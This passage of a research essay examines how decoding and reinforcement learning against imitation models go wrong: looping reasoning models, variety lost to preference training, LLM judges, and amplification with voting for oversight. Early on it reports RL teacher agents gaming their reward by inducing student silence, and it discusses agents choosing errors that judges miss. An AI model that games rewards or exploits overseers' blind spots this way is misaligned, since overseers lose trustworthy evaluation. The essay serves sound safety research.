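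With the usual fixed penalty per token, the agent either never learned anything or ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy. The team therefore built a network that could not exceed a total budget for each conversation. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but the team discarded one of the four because it learned too little.

The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher could reliably start a pattern of mutual silence, and it also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget trying to establish silence, with moderate success.

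Most of the divergence from the imitator came in the first few empty turns. After that, the empty turns already in the transcript made further silence likely, much as repeated phrases made further repetition likely in GPT-2. When the team retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, silence was about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the budget per token had halved.

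GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The figures show how often it chose each side, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the untrained model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against the untrained model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

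More freedom to pursue the reward made the teacher simpler and worse, which is unsurprising because the reward favoured silence. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. A frequency of one in 22,000 corresponds to about 10 nats, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. If they are right, the agents stayed within 10 nats of the imitator while being more than 10 nats from the people it imitates.

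However, nobody counted such conversations. Web text may contain many transcripts with missing lines, in which case Mixtral's predictions could accurately reflect faulty data, as Yoshida suspects of some translation models.

The student's decoding may also have contributed. The team generated the student's replies at a temperature of 0.05, which is close to greedy decoding, so once silence became the most likely reply, the student would nearly always continue it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) gives some evidence that a predictable partner is easier to exploit. It trained agents against a simulated user at temperatures of 0.1 and 1. The agent trained at 0.1 kept scoring well with its own simulator, but its performance with a different simulated user rose and then fell. The agent trained at 1 did not show this decline. So sampling from an imitator can make it more robust to another system optimising against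 it, as well as more representative of the person.

### Blank translations and silent teachers

Like the blank translations, the silent teacher is a simple output that sampling rarely produces but that is probable enough for a search to find. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result to adversarial images, which differ only slightly from ordinary photographs but cause a classifier to make a mistake the attacker has chosen.

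Exact search, though, returned blanks because they were the most probable output, whereas the teacher used part of its budget to make silence likely because of the reward. With a different reward, it might have settled on flattery or a phrase that confused the classifier. Blocking blank replies would therefore not solve the problem, because the teacher would look for the next most rewarding behaviour within its budget.

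Improving the imitator also affects the two problems differently. Even a perfect imitator can have a bad mode, as the biased coin does. But with a perfect imitator, the KL penalty would exclude everything the expert never does, as its designers intended. An agent could still choose the expert's rare mistakes every time if they earned a high reward. Such mistakes would also be harder to notice than a blank translation, because a search for a judge's approval favours errors that the judge misses. The worst case that the density ratio permits is therefore a more realistic worry when a reward drives the search.

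### Limits of the argument

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns an unrealistic algorithm. They argue that if extremely careful and open-minded prediction has this flaw, increasingly careful real systems may have it too. Their experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour with only a small KL penalty, but not that highly rewarding strategies are generally simple. The models were also too weak to show the catastrophic failure that the theorem describes. Dymetman notes that some recent training methods drop the KL penalty entirely.

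As a remedy, they propose a cautious imitator that asks a person for help, but nobody has a practical way to build a faithful version. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. Another LessWrong reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something a person couldn't. The block-stacking robot has the same difficulty on a small scale, since its teacher never succeeded slowly.

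In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to relax this restriction. Their agent usually maximises reward, but its model of the world allows for a huge loss that has never occurred, which makes it wary of anything new. When its expected reward falls too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its reward-seeking part never triggers an event that a sufficiently short program can recognise unless a mentor has triggered it before. This agent, too, relies on a form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

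## Whether newer and further-trained models still show the problem

Most of the bad modes described so far came from translation systems, GPT-2 and a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023. Developers have since built far larger models and trained them further to follow instructions, please human raters and solve hard problems. If these changes have fixed the bad modes, the earlier results are mostly of historical interest. But the changes may also have altered the distribution so that even ancestral sampling returns something close to the mode. Some evidence supports both possibilities, and repetitive loops have reappeared in models that write out their reasoning.

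### Loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of working before it answers. For *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, researchers from MIT, Microsoft Research and the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times.

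All nine models looped at low temperatures. The rates under greedy decoding for seven of them were:

| Model | Parameters | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 49% |
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 37% |
| Llama, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
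| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

Within each family, larger models looped less, and most loops disappeared at higher temperatures. Loops were usually more common on hard problems. With greedy decoding, the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its responses to 20 hard problems and 13% of its responses to 20 easy ones.

The other two models, both reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi-4, looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeatedly wrote that they would now give it in plain text. They looped in 43% and 45% of responses, while the ordinary instruction-trained Phi-4 rarely looped. The version at 45% had received some extra reinforcement learning, which apparently didn't reduce looping. The team suspects the training data is the cause, since written reasoning contains a lot of restating and backtracking.

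### A student that loops more than its teacher

OpenThinker3 learned from solutions that QwQ-32B wrote. Under greedy decoding, the smaller student looped in 30% of responses and the teacher in 4%. If the student had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly, it would have picked the same tokens and looped just as rarely, so greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation. This is better evidence of model error than the earlier experiments could provide, because the imitated "expert" is a model that researchers can run with greedy decoding too.

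In one problem, twelve letters form six two-letter words, and the solver has to find the chance that the alphabetically last word contains a G. The student kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. The team cut off the student's text just before the final loop and had both models continue it greedily, five times each. Only the student got stuck, and it did so every time. The team also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

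The team's main explanation resembles the code review example, where sixty wordings split the probability of a warning. Suppose an expert names the faulty function in 70% of reviews, which is the expert's mode, and writes "Looks good" in the other 30%. An imitator might learn that such code has a flaw without being able to find it. If five functions look equally suspicious, training with log loss leads it to give each one a probability of 14%, and "Looks good" becomes its mode. In general, if an easy option has probability p and the model can't tell the right option from n − 1 others, each of the n gets (1 − p)/n. Greedy decoding then picks the easy option whenever p is larger than that. In a chain of reasoning, the easy option is often to restate a fact or start again, which brings the model back to the same choice.

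To test this, the team trained small transformers on a puzzle. A start point leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. The model is given a shuffled list of the connections and imitates a walker who moves towards the goal 70% of the time and jumps back to the start 30% of the time. Under greedy decoding, a perfect imitator would go straight to the goal. The trained model hadn't learned to pick the right path, so it kept going back to the start. It solved 5.5% of the puzzles, whereas choosing a path at random would solve 20%. With shorter paths, the right choice was easier to learn and greedy decoding worked almost perfectly.

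Sampling helped when the walker in the training data also tried some wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, the model solved about 72% of these puzzles, and almost none under greedy decoding. But its walks averaged 67 steps, while a perfect imitator's would average 25. The team calls temperature a stopgap because randomness let the model escape loops without correcting its probabilities.

In another experiment, the walker chose among the five paths at random and returned to the start after each dead end. The model learned roughly equal probabilities for the paths but tended to favour the same ones on every visit. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to them and solved 44% of the puzzles, while sampling solved about 99%. The team attributes the loops to small, persistent learning errors. However, a perfect model would give all five paths exactly equal probabilities, and greedy decoding would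 still repeat one path forever if it always broke ties the same way. Greedy decoding therefore seems to be at least as much a cause of these loops as the learning errors. The loops disappeared when the walks in the training data slightly favoured untried paths.

Many repetitive loops may depend on a single error where they begin. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) studies pruned models, which have had parts of their network removed to make them smaller. Its measure of repetition was 26.6% under greedy decoding and 5.9% under sampling. Replacing two tokens where a loop began cut these figures to 10.8% and 0.7%.

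### What developers advise

Developers of reasoning models know about the loops. Alibaba's documentation for Qwen3 recommends a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning mode and warns users in capitals not to use greedy decoding, because it can cause "endless repetitions". *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gives the usual recommended range as 0.6 to 1. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly advises leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance on mathematics and reasoning.

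Users of some newer models can no longer change the temperature. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, Google ignores any temperature users set, and it plans to return an error in future models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default. Neither company gives looping as its reason, so these changes don't show that the newest models loop. But they leave users little opportunity for mode-seeking decoding and make the quality of the model's distribution more important.

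Recommended settings don't remove every loop. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, one user reports endless reasoning in 3% to 5% of requests when sending more than 100 at once. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) finds that GPT-OSS and Qwen models still degenerate into repeated text when left to write on any subject, typically after 6,000 to 7,000 characters. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes loops that repeat an argument in different words, which filters for repeated phrases miss.

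Many recommended settings also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) examines cases in which this removes every token that could end a loop, so the loop never ends. Some developers also penalize words the model has already used. A forum post by PhilippeEiffel, in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, quotes settings for Qwen3.6 that include such a penalty and a temperature of 1.0.

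### How preference training narrows the distribution

Loops occur with greedy decoding and low temperatures, but preference training can cause a different fault that remains when the temperature is 1. In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that raters tend to favour replies to which the original model already gives a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, a tendency known as typicality bias.

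Typicality bias would make a model learn something like power sampling by default, because it makes the reward increase with a reply's log-probability. If the bias adds c × ln P(y) to the reward, where P is the original model, the earlier formula for a KL penalty of strength β gives a power of 1 + c/β. In the code review, if c equals β and the raters have no other preferences, the power is 2, and the trained model would write "Looks good" half the time, up from 12%. Ancestral sampling would have a density ratio of 1 relative to the trained model, but the ratio for "Looks good" relative to the original imitator would be about 4.2.

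Other small preferences can narrow the distribution. If β is 0.1 and raters give one of the sixty warnings a reward 0.3 higher than the rest, that warning becomes about 20 times as likely as each of the others. It then makes up a quarter of all warnings, up from one in sixty.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traced the loss of variety to preference training. The earlier training on example replies had preserved variety. After preference training, all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. That is not always a defect, because many factual questions have only one right answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than their targets, and that further training on examples can correct either too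 much or too little variety.

Narrowing can also give a model a sensible mode, because it concentrates probability on fewer good replies. By the earlier arithmetic, if the entropy of good replies fell from 40 bits to 10, a blank would have to occur about once in 1,000 replies to become the mode, rather than about once in a trillion. This may partly explain why Yoshida and colleagues found fewer blank modes after instruction training, although blanks had also become less probable. In that case, the change that improves the mode also makes samples less representative of the expert.

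### Random numbers, games and poems

A simple test of variety is to ask a model for a random number. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1, which had only been pre-trained, with four further-trained versions. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers.

The base model had a mild preference for 7. The further-trained models had a much stronger one, and Meta's own instruction-trained version answered 7 most of the time. On a standard measure of distance from equal frequencies, the further-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far off as the base model. A version that had only learned from example replies was the least affected. Models with 70 billion parameters did worse than those with 8 billion.

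When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the overall counts of each number were more even, but the lists still weren't random. The further-trained models most often produced lists with no repeats. A random list usually has about three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none.

Predictability hurt performance in games. In hide-and-seek, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always searched the likeliest hiding place. A player who hid at random would escape about 86% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds, and Meta's instruction-trained version in 31.0%. The models ranked similarly in rock-paper-scissors.

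West and Potts also ran small poetry contests on four topics. Human judges rated a base-model poem the most original every time, but never rated one the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This fits the idea that human ratings push models towards familiar text, although four topics is a small sample.

A larger comparison in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) confirms the result for numbers. In all 15 usable pairs of models, the instruction-trained version spread its answers less evenly than its base version. The instruction-trained models usually favoured 3 when choosing from 1 to 5 and 7 when choosing from 1 to 10. When they chose from 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42.

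These tests show that later training reduces variety, but a better test of imitation would compare the model's answers with people's actual answers, not with equal frequencies. People also favour 7 when asked for a random number, so an accurate imitator would too.

### Asking for the distribution in words

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses survey data to compare the answers models sample with the distributions they describe. When asked to answer as different members of a population, the models kept giving the same answer, even after changes to the temperature, sampling rule and prompt. They made less than half the error when asked to describe how people's answers would be distributed. Training had evidently preserved information about how people vary, even though repeated sampling no longer showed it.

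Verbalized sampling, a method from 2025, uses this knowledge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of prompting a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A program then picks one at random according to the stated probabilities. The method requires no further training and no access to the model's internal probabilities.

For the code review, a user could ask for the verdicts the expert might reach and how likely each is. If the model wrote 60% for a flaw and 40% for approval, the program would choose a warning 60% of the time, even if direct sampling nearly always returned "Looks good". The method is only as good as these stated probabilities, which the model generates as text and which the log loss used in pre-training does not directly test as forecasts. A short list also leaves out rare replies, which could include a serious objection that one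 expert in a thousand would raise.

Changing the sampling rule may not be enough to recover lost variety. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match the range of good answers. Raising the temperature makes bad tokens more likely along with good ones.

### Lost variety as a safety problem

The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that lost entropy matters for safety as well as for creative writing, because disagreement among a model's answers can reveal that they are made up. Repeated samples should name the same work if the model has learned the reference, and different works if it has learned only what references look like. Researchers can group the samples by meaning and measure the entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy. This detects invented answers fairly well, but it fails when a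 model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

For example, suppose a model doesn't know a reference and gives one invented title a probability of 10% and 18 others 5% each. Five samples would almost never all agree. If later training raised these probabilities to the eighth power and rescaled them, the first title would have a probability of 93%. The user would then see all five samples name it about 71% of the time, even though the model was still guessing.

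Demski's remedy is to keep the model closer to a sound statistical model of its data. When someone asks a chatbot for a news article from 2030, nobody can tell whether the result is a real extrapolation, science fiction or something written to please. Demski would label training texts with facts such as the author, date and type of publication, so that a user could ask for "news article" and "2030" directly. The model would also learn to infer such facts, including the date, from the text.

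Several checks would make the answers more consistent:

- The author the model infers from a text should match the author it was asked to imitate.
- Translating through a chain of languages should give the same distribution as translating directly.
- Asking for someone's "father" or "male parent" should give the same result.

Demski would preserve entropy by adding many sampling exercises, such as drawing numbers from a stated distribution or producing baby names from a given year at their true frequencies, hoping that the skill would carry over to other questions. Demski doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and notes that even a carefully labelled model could still draw on science fiction when asked about 2030, since no training text comes from that year. The consistency checks are also limited, because a model can be consistent and still misrepresent the expert.

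### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to search for the modes of current open models, using the same prompts on the base, instruction-trained, preference-trained and reasoning versions of one model. If later training makes the modes good replies without narrowing the distribution, they should remain improbable. If it mainly narrows the distribution, the modes should become good replies with much higher probabilities than a person would give them.

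Exact search may be too slow for large models and long replies, but researchers can test for blanks with little compute. A single run of the model gives the probability that it ends its reply immediately, which they can compare with the probability of the likeliest real reply found by sampling or beam search. If the real reply is more probable, the blank isn't the mode. If the blank is more probable, it still may not be the mode, because the search could have missed a more probable reply. For reasoning models, whose most probable text may not contain the most probable answer, researchers could also sample many chains of working and count how often each answer appears.

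*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* tests 17 models by repeatedly choosing the most probable next token given only the previous two. In eight of them, a large share of random starts ended with one token repeating forever. This happened at every size of Pythia tested but at no size of GPT-Neo, although both families were trained on the same collection of text, which suggests that neither scale nor data fully determines the behaviour. But when the window grew to 16 tokens, the repetition vanished in four of the six models tested, so the two-token test is too far from ordinary use to be good evidence about full replies.

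Outsiders can't run most of these tests on closed models. Google and Anthropic fix the temperature on their newer models. They also no longer let users supply the beginning of a reply, which makes it harder to see how a model would continue a particular text. The developers could run the searches and publish the results.

Researchers would need many experts to answer the same questions to find out whether a model's distribution of answers has moved away from that of people. If 60% of experts would warn about a code change, asking 100 reviewers would estimate that share to within about ten percentage points, and researchers could compare the estimate with samples from the model at each stage of training. To study repetitive loops, they could train a series of student models on one teacher model and measure how far each student diverges from it. If the students' rate of looping falls to the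 teacher's as the divergence shrinks, learning errors are the main cause.

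## What mode-seeking does to imitated overseers and to amplification

An overseer can be a single model that scores a piece of work. Developers already use language models this way, as "LLM judges", to compare systems and to supply rewards in training. A judge assigns a probability to every score on the scale, so a developer with access to the probabilities can use all of them instead of taking the most likely score.

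For example, an imitator of the code reviewer might rate three changes for safety, from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe):

| Change | Predicted scores | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (70%), 1 (30%) | 5 | 3.8 |
| B | 4 (60%), 5 (40%) | 4 | 4.4 |
| C | 4 (80%), 3 (20%) | 4 | 3.8 |

Ranking the changes by their modal score makes A the safest, although the expert would call it dangerous three times in ten. Ranking by the mean puts B first but ties A with C, which the expert would never call dangerous. A more cautious rule would use the lowest score with a probability of at least 10%, which is 1 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. The density ratio is a poor guide to this problem, because always giving A a 5 has a ratio of only 1.4 but removes the warning completely.

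### The most likely score and the average score

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares taking the mode of a judge's distribution, by greedy decoding, with taking the mean, by multiplying each option by its probability and adding the results. GPT-4o and three smaller open models judged pairs of replies from RewardBench and MT-Bench, which record which reply is better. The judges scored the replies separately, scored them together, or just named the better one, with or without writing an explanation first. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges scored replies separately and without explanations, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

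Most of that gain came from ties, which counted as half right. The mode gave both replies the same score on a nine-point scale in 17% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 35% of Llama's. On those pairs, the mean chose correctly 72% and 69% of the time, which accounts for about 3.7 of GPT-4o's 4.0 points and 6.7 of Llama's 7.1. So the experiment is mainly evidence that the mode is too coarse, and weaker evidence that the mode hides warnings. Wang and colleagues also tried a rule that gives a reply a low score if the judge model assigns even a 1% chance to a score that low. This rule beat the mode for both models on both tests, but it did not beat the mean.

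In the two scoring formats, the mean was more accurate without a written explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Wang and colleagues decoded the explanations greedily, so each score followed a single line of argument. With explanations, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean then leaves out the scores that other explanations would have led to. Averaging the scores from many sampled explanations would include them, but they did not test this.

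They also found that combining probabilities before choosing a verdict helps. Judges can favour a reply because of its position, so they presented each pair in both orders. In one test with Llama, accuracy was 56.7% when they chose the most likely verdict for each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first and then chose.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the mean score beats the mode, or most likely score, in most runs. They trained a program to combine scores from six small judges. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.263 using only the modes, 0.310 using only the means, and 0.367 using both, so the mode adds some information beyond the mean.

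### How a bland answer spreads through amplification

In amplification, copies of a model use one another's answers, so a bad answer can affect later ones. In a code review, mode-seeking decoding could cause trouble at each step:

1. **Splitting the question.** H′, the imitator of the human, writes the subquestions. A specific one, such as whether a user with an expired session can still export data, has many possible wordings. "Does it pass the tests?" has few, so it is more likely to be the mode. If H′ never asks about expired sessions, nothing in the later steps will show that an answer is missing.
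2. **Answering.** Copies of the assistant X answer the subquestions. H′ can notice a blank answer and ask again. If X gives blanks 8% of the time, sampling produces two in a row only 0.64% of the time, whereas greedy decoding gives the same blank again. "Looks good" is more dangerous because it passes for a real answer.
3. **Combining.** H′ reads the subanswers and writes a verdict. If they all say "Looks good", even a careful person would probably approve the change.
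4. **Distillation.** X trains on the resulting questions and verdicts. If every verdict was the mode, the data contains no other verdict, and log loss teaches X to give that one a probability near 1. Ancestral sampling from X will then return it too.

Low temperatures can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose a one-word verdict is "approve" 55% of the time and "warn" 45%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so if each model learned only from the previous model's verdicts, warnings would fall to 40% after one round, 17% after three and 0.2% after five. At a temperature of 1, they would stay at 45%, apart from learning errors. In real amplification, new decisions by the human could correct this drift, provided the subanswers still gave some sign of the flaw.

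The density ratio also grows with the number of copies. If the expert writes "Looks good" with probability 0.12, a hundred independent copies would all write it with probability 0.12¹⁰⁰. A system in which all hundred copies always write it has a ratio of about 10⁹². Each copy gives an answer that the expert sometimes gives, but a hundred experts would practically never all give it.

A stock reply can also be useful. In the toy problems of Christiano and colleagues, the program that stood in for the human returned "?" when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. If X has no idea which of 64 points in a graph is the right answer, it might give "?" a probability of 10% and each point 1.4%. The mode is then "?", and the next copy up may well return "?" too. This is better here than sampling, which would return a wrong point 89% of the time, because "?" at least shows that the answer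 is missing.

No experiment has tested whether bland answers spread in this way. Christiano and colleagues did not compare decoding rules in their toy problems.

### A hundred answers that all have to be right

Ordinary mistakes also add up. In those toy problems, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers. If a verdict depends on 100 answers and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

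Voting can greatly improve this. If the system draws three answers to each subquestion and takes the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. All 100 majority answers are then right about 97% of the time.

Under greedy decoding, the three copies give the same answer, so voting adds nothing. But voting may be unnecessary. If the right answer to every question has a probability of 99% and only one wording, the mode is always right. The comparison depends on where the 1% error rate comes from. The table gives the chance that all 100 answers are right.

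| Source of the errors | One sample | Majority of three samples | Always the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips on every question | 37% | 97% | 100% |
| Half random slips, half fixed mistakes | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| Fixed mistakes on 1% of questions | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| One stock wrong reply to every question, with right answers split among 100 wordings | 37% | 97% | 0% |

In the last case, the stock reply has a probability of 1% and each correct wording has 0.99%, so the mode is wrong every time. With enough samples, a majority vote also finds a mode, but it is the most common answer rather than the most common wording. This works only if differently worded answers can be recognised as agreeing. Sampling and voting therefore have a clear advantage over searching for the mode when answers have many wordings, but little or none when they have only one.

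### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to this calculation. The experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced one move and the resulting position, and the system kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

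If the right answer has a probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With a 1% error rate, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four would give about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Because the model's actual error rate was lower, a lead of three was enough, and the system made no mistakes.

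Its votes were close to greedy, with a temperature of 0 for the first and 0.1 for the rest, but its errors still varied enough for voting to work. In two preliminary runs on the same 10,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1, no step was wrong both times. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted removed some of these shared errors.

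The puzzle suited voting because each position had one right move under the strategy in the prompt, and the team required answers to match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having an insight, and tested only the first. An overseer has to decide what to ask, and useful subquestions rarely match word for word. The system also did no distillation, so the result doesn't show whether errors grow over repeated rounds of training.

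### When samples share their mistakes

One objection to voting is that samples from the same model are far from independent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The main test used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose written reasoning users can turn on or off. In all ten comparisons, turning it on made wrong answers more likely to match. For the smaller model on competition mathematics, the rate rose from 38% to 51%.

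Voting still helped, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which most samples were wrong. Taking eight samples instead of one recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy on mathematics, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Weighting the votes by signs of confidence never reliably improved on a simple majority. With the smaller Qwen3 model, more probable answers were more often right when reasoning was off but more often wrong when it was on, which is another reason not to use probability as a measure of quality.

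Voting can also lower accuracy. If each sample is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers all agree, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and the mode is always wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Althoubi, 2026) finds that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of hard science problems for one model and 66% for another. The average score need not fall, since the gains on other problems may be larger. But in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three Gemini samples scored 77.4% overall, compared with 78.5% for a single call, because the samples misread the videos in the same way.

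Using different models solves only part of the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, share more errors.

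Averaging scores has a similar limit. If the errors of m judges have equal variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). Liu and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.78 among their six judges. At that correlation, averaging all six removes only about 18% of the variance, and adding more similar judges could never remove more than 22%.

These findings weaken the case for sampling several answers, but they don't favour greedy decoding, because greedy copies all make the same mistakes. They also mean the 97% in the earlier calculation is a best case. A realistic figure depends on how many of the errors recur in every sample, and nobody has measured that for an imitated overseer on open questions.

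### Reliability amplification

Christiano anticipated in 2016 that amplification would make errors more common. If a decision depends on many others, a small failure rate can approach 100% after a few rounds. He therefore proposed alternating amplification with reliability amplification, which turns a policy that usually works into one that works more often.

The simplest version samples three agents from the policy, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. The agents then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each agent has a 1% chance of being bad, at least two of the three are bad only about 0.03% of the time, but exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. If the good agents can't recognise the bad proposal, the system picks it in a third of those cases, and the failure rate stays at 1%. If they recognise it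 often enough that the system picks it in only a thirtieth of those cases, the failure rate falls to about 0.13%.

This scheme needs a decoder that samples, because three greedy copies with the same prompt would propose the same action and leave nothing to vote on. Even with sampling, voting can fail. Christiano imagines a policy that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents can't recognise one another's good answers, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. Searching for the mode would be riskier, because all 100 answers are equally probable and a tiny error in the model could make the bad one the mode.

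The larger the tree, the more reliability the second step must add. In the earlier case, each verdict needs 100 answers and all errors are independent. With a majority of three, a 1% error rate in the answers becomes about 3% in the verdicts. If the distilled model keeps that rate and the next round needs 100 of its answers, the rate rises to 22%, and after a third round the system almost always fails. With a majority of five, the first round reduces the error rate from 1% to about 0.1%, and later rounds reduce it further. Christiano says more generally that the combination works if errors start out rare enough and the second step reduces them more than proportionally.

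Voting is also difficult for tasks that require a series of consistent choices, such as writing a long program. If three agents have different plans, voting on the first action commits the group to a plan that only one of them may understand, and the others can't take over if that agent fails. To avoid this, they would have to agree on a plan before voting on actions. Greedy copies would all choose the same plan, but they would also share any flaw in it.

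One reader objected that voting makes things worse on any question where the agents usually fail. Such questions belong to a separate problem, security amplification, which concerns inputs that reliably cause bad behaviour. The division makes sense in theory, but an average error rate doesn't distinguish consistent mistakes from random ones, so a developer would have to ask each question many times to tell them apart.

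### Imitating answers or rewarding approval

Amplification can train X on human approval instead of training it to copy the amplified human. In this approval-based version, X writes two answers, a human decides which is better with the help of further subquestions, and reinforcement learning makes the preferred kind more likely. Christiano and the research organisation Ought moved towards this version mostly for reasons unrelated to decoding.

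The main reason is that the amplified human may be too capable for X to match, and copying an answer exactly can be harder than solving the problem. As with the block-stacking robot, the closest imitation might then fail at the task. One participant in the discussion suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. Another participant gave a practical reason, which was that approval-based training makes experiments with people easier to run, partly because of the size of the trees.

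Hubinger prefers imitation because its ideal result, HCH, is easier to describe, and we can reason about what a tree of carefully instructed people would do. Approval-based training puts an approval-seeking model between each human and the next, and people sometimes approve of things they shouldn't. Hubinger doubts it would help to have raters write their own answers first and then judge how closely the model's answers match, since seeing the model's answers might change their minds. One participant agreed that imitation was probably safer for problems that people can split up without a search. For other problems, the people in the tree might have to search for answers that win approval, which would bring back the same danger.

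Decoding affects this disagreement in a way the participants did not discuss. If the human's answers vary, a perfect imitator of HCH has a distribution of answers, and only sampling reproduces it. Taking the mode at every point gives a different tree, in which each person gives their most common reply. Hubinger's argument about carefully instructed people doesn't automatically apply to that tree. The capacity problem makes this worse, because a stock reply can become the mode when a model can't work out the right answer.

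Once training is finished, the output of a model trained for approval depends less on the decoder. Training has already concentrated the model's probability on answers that raters like, so its samples and its mode should often agree. But the pressure towards a few favoured answers now comes from training, which has the problems of optimising against an imperfect judge. Training also requires sampling, because raters need different answers to compare.

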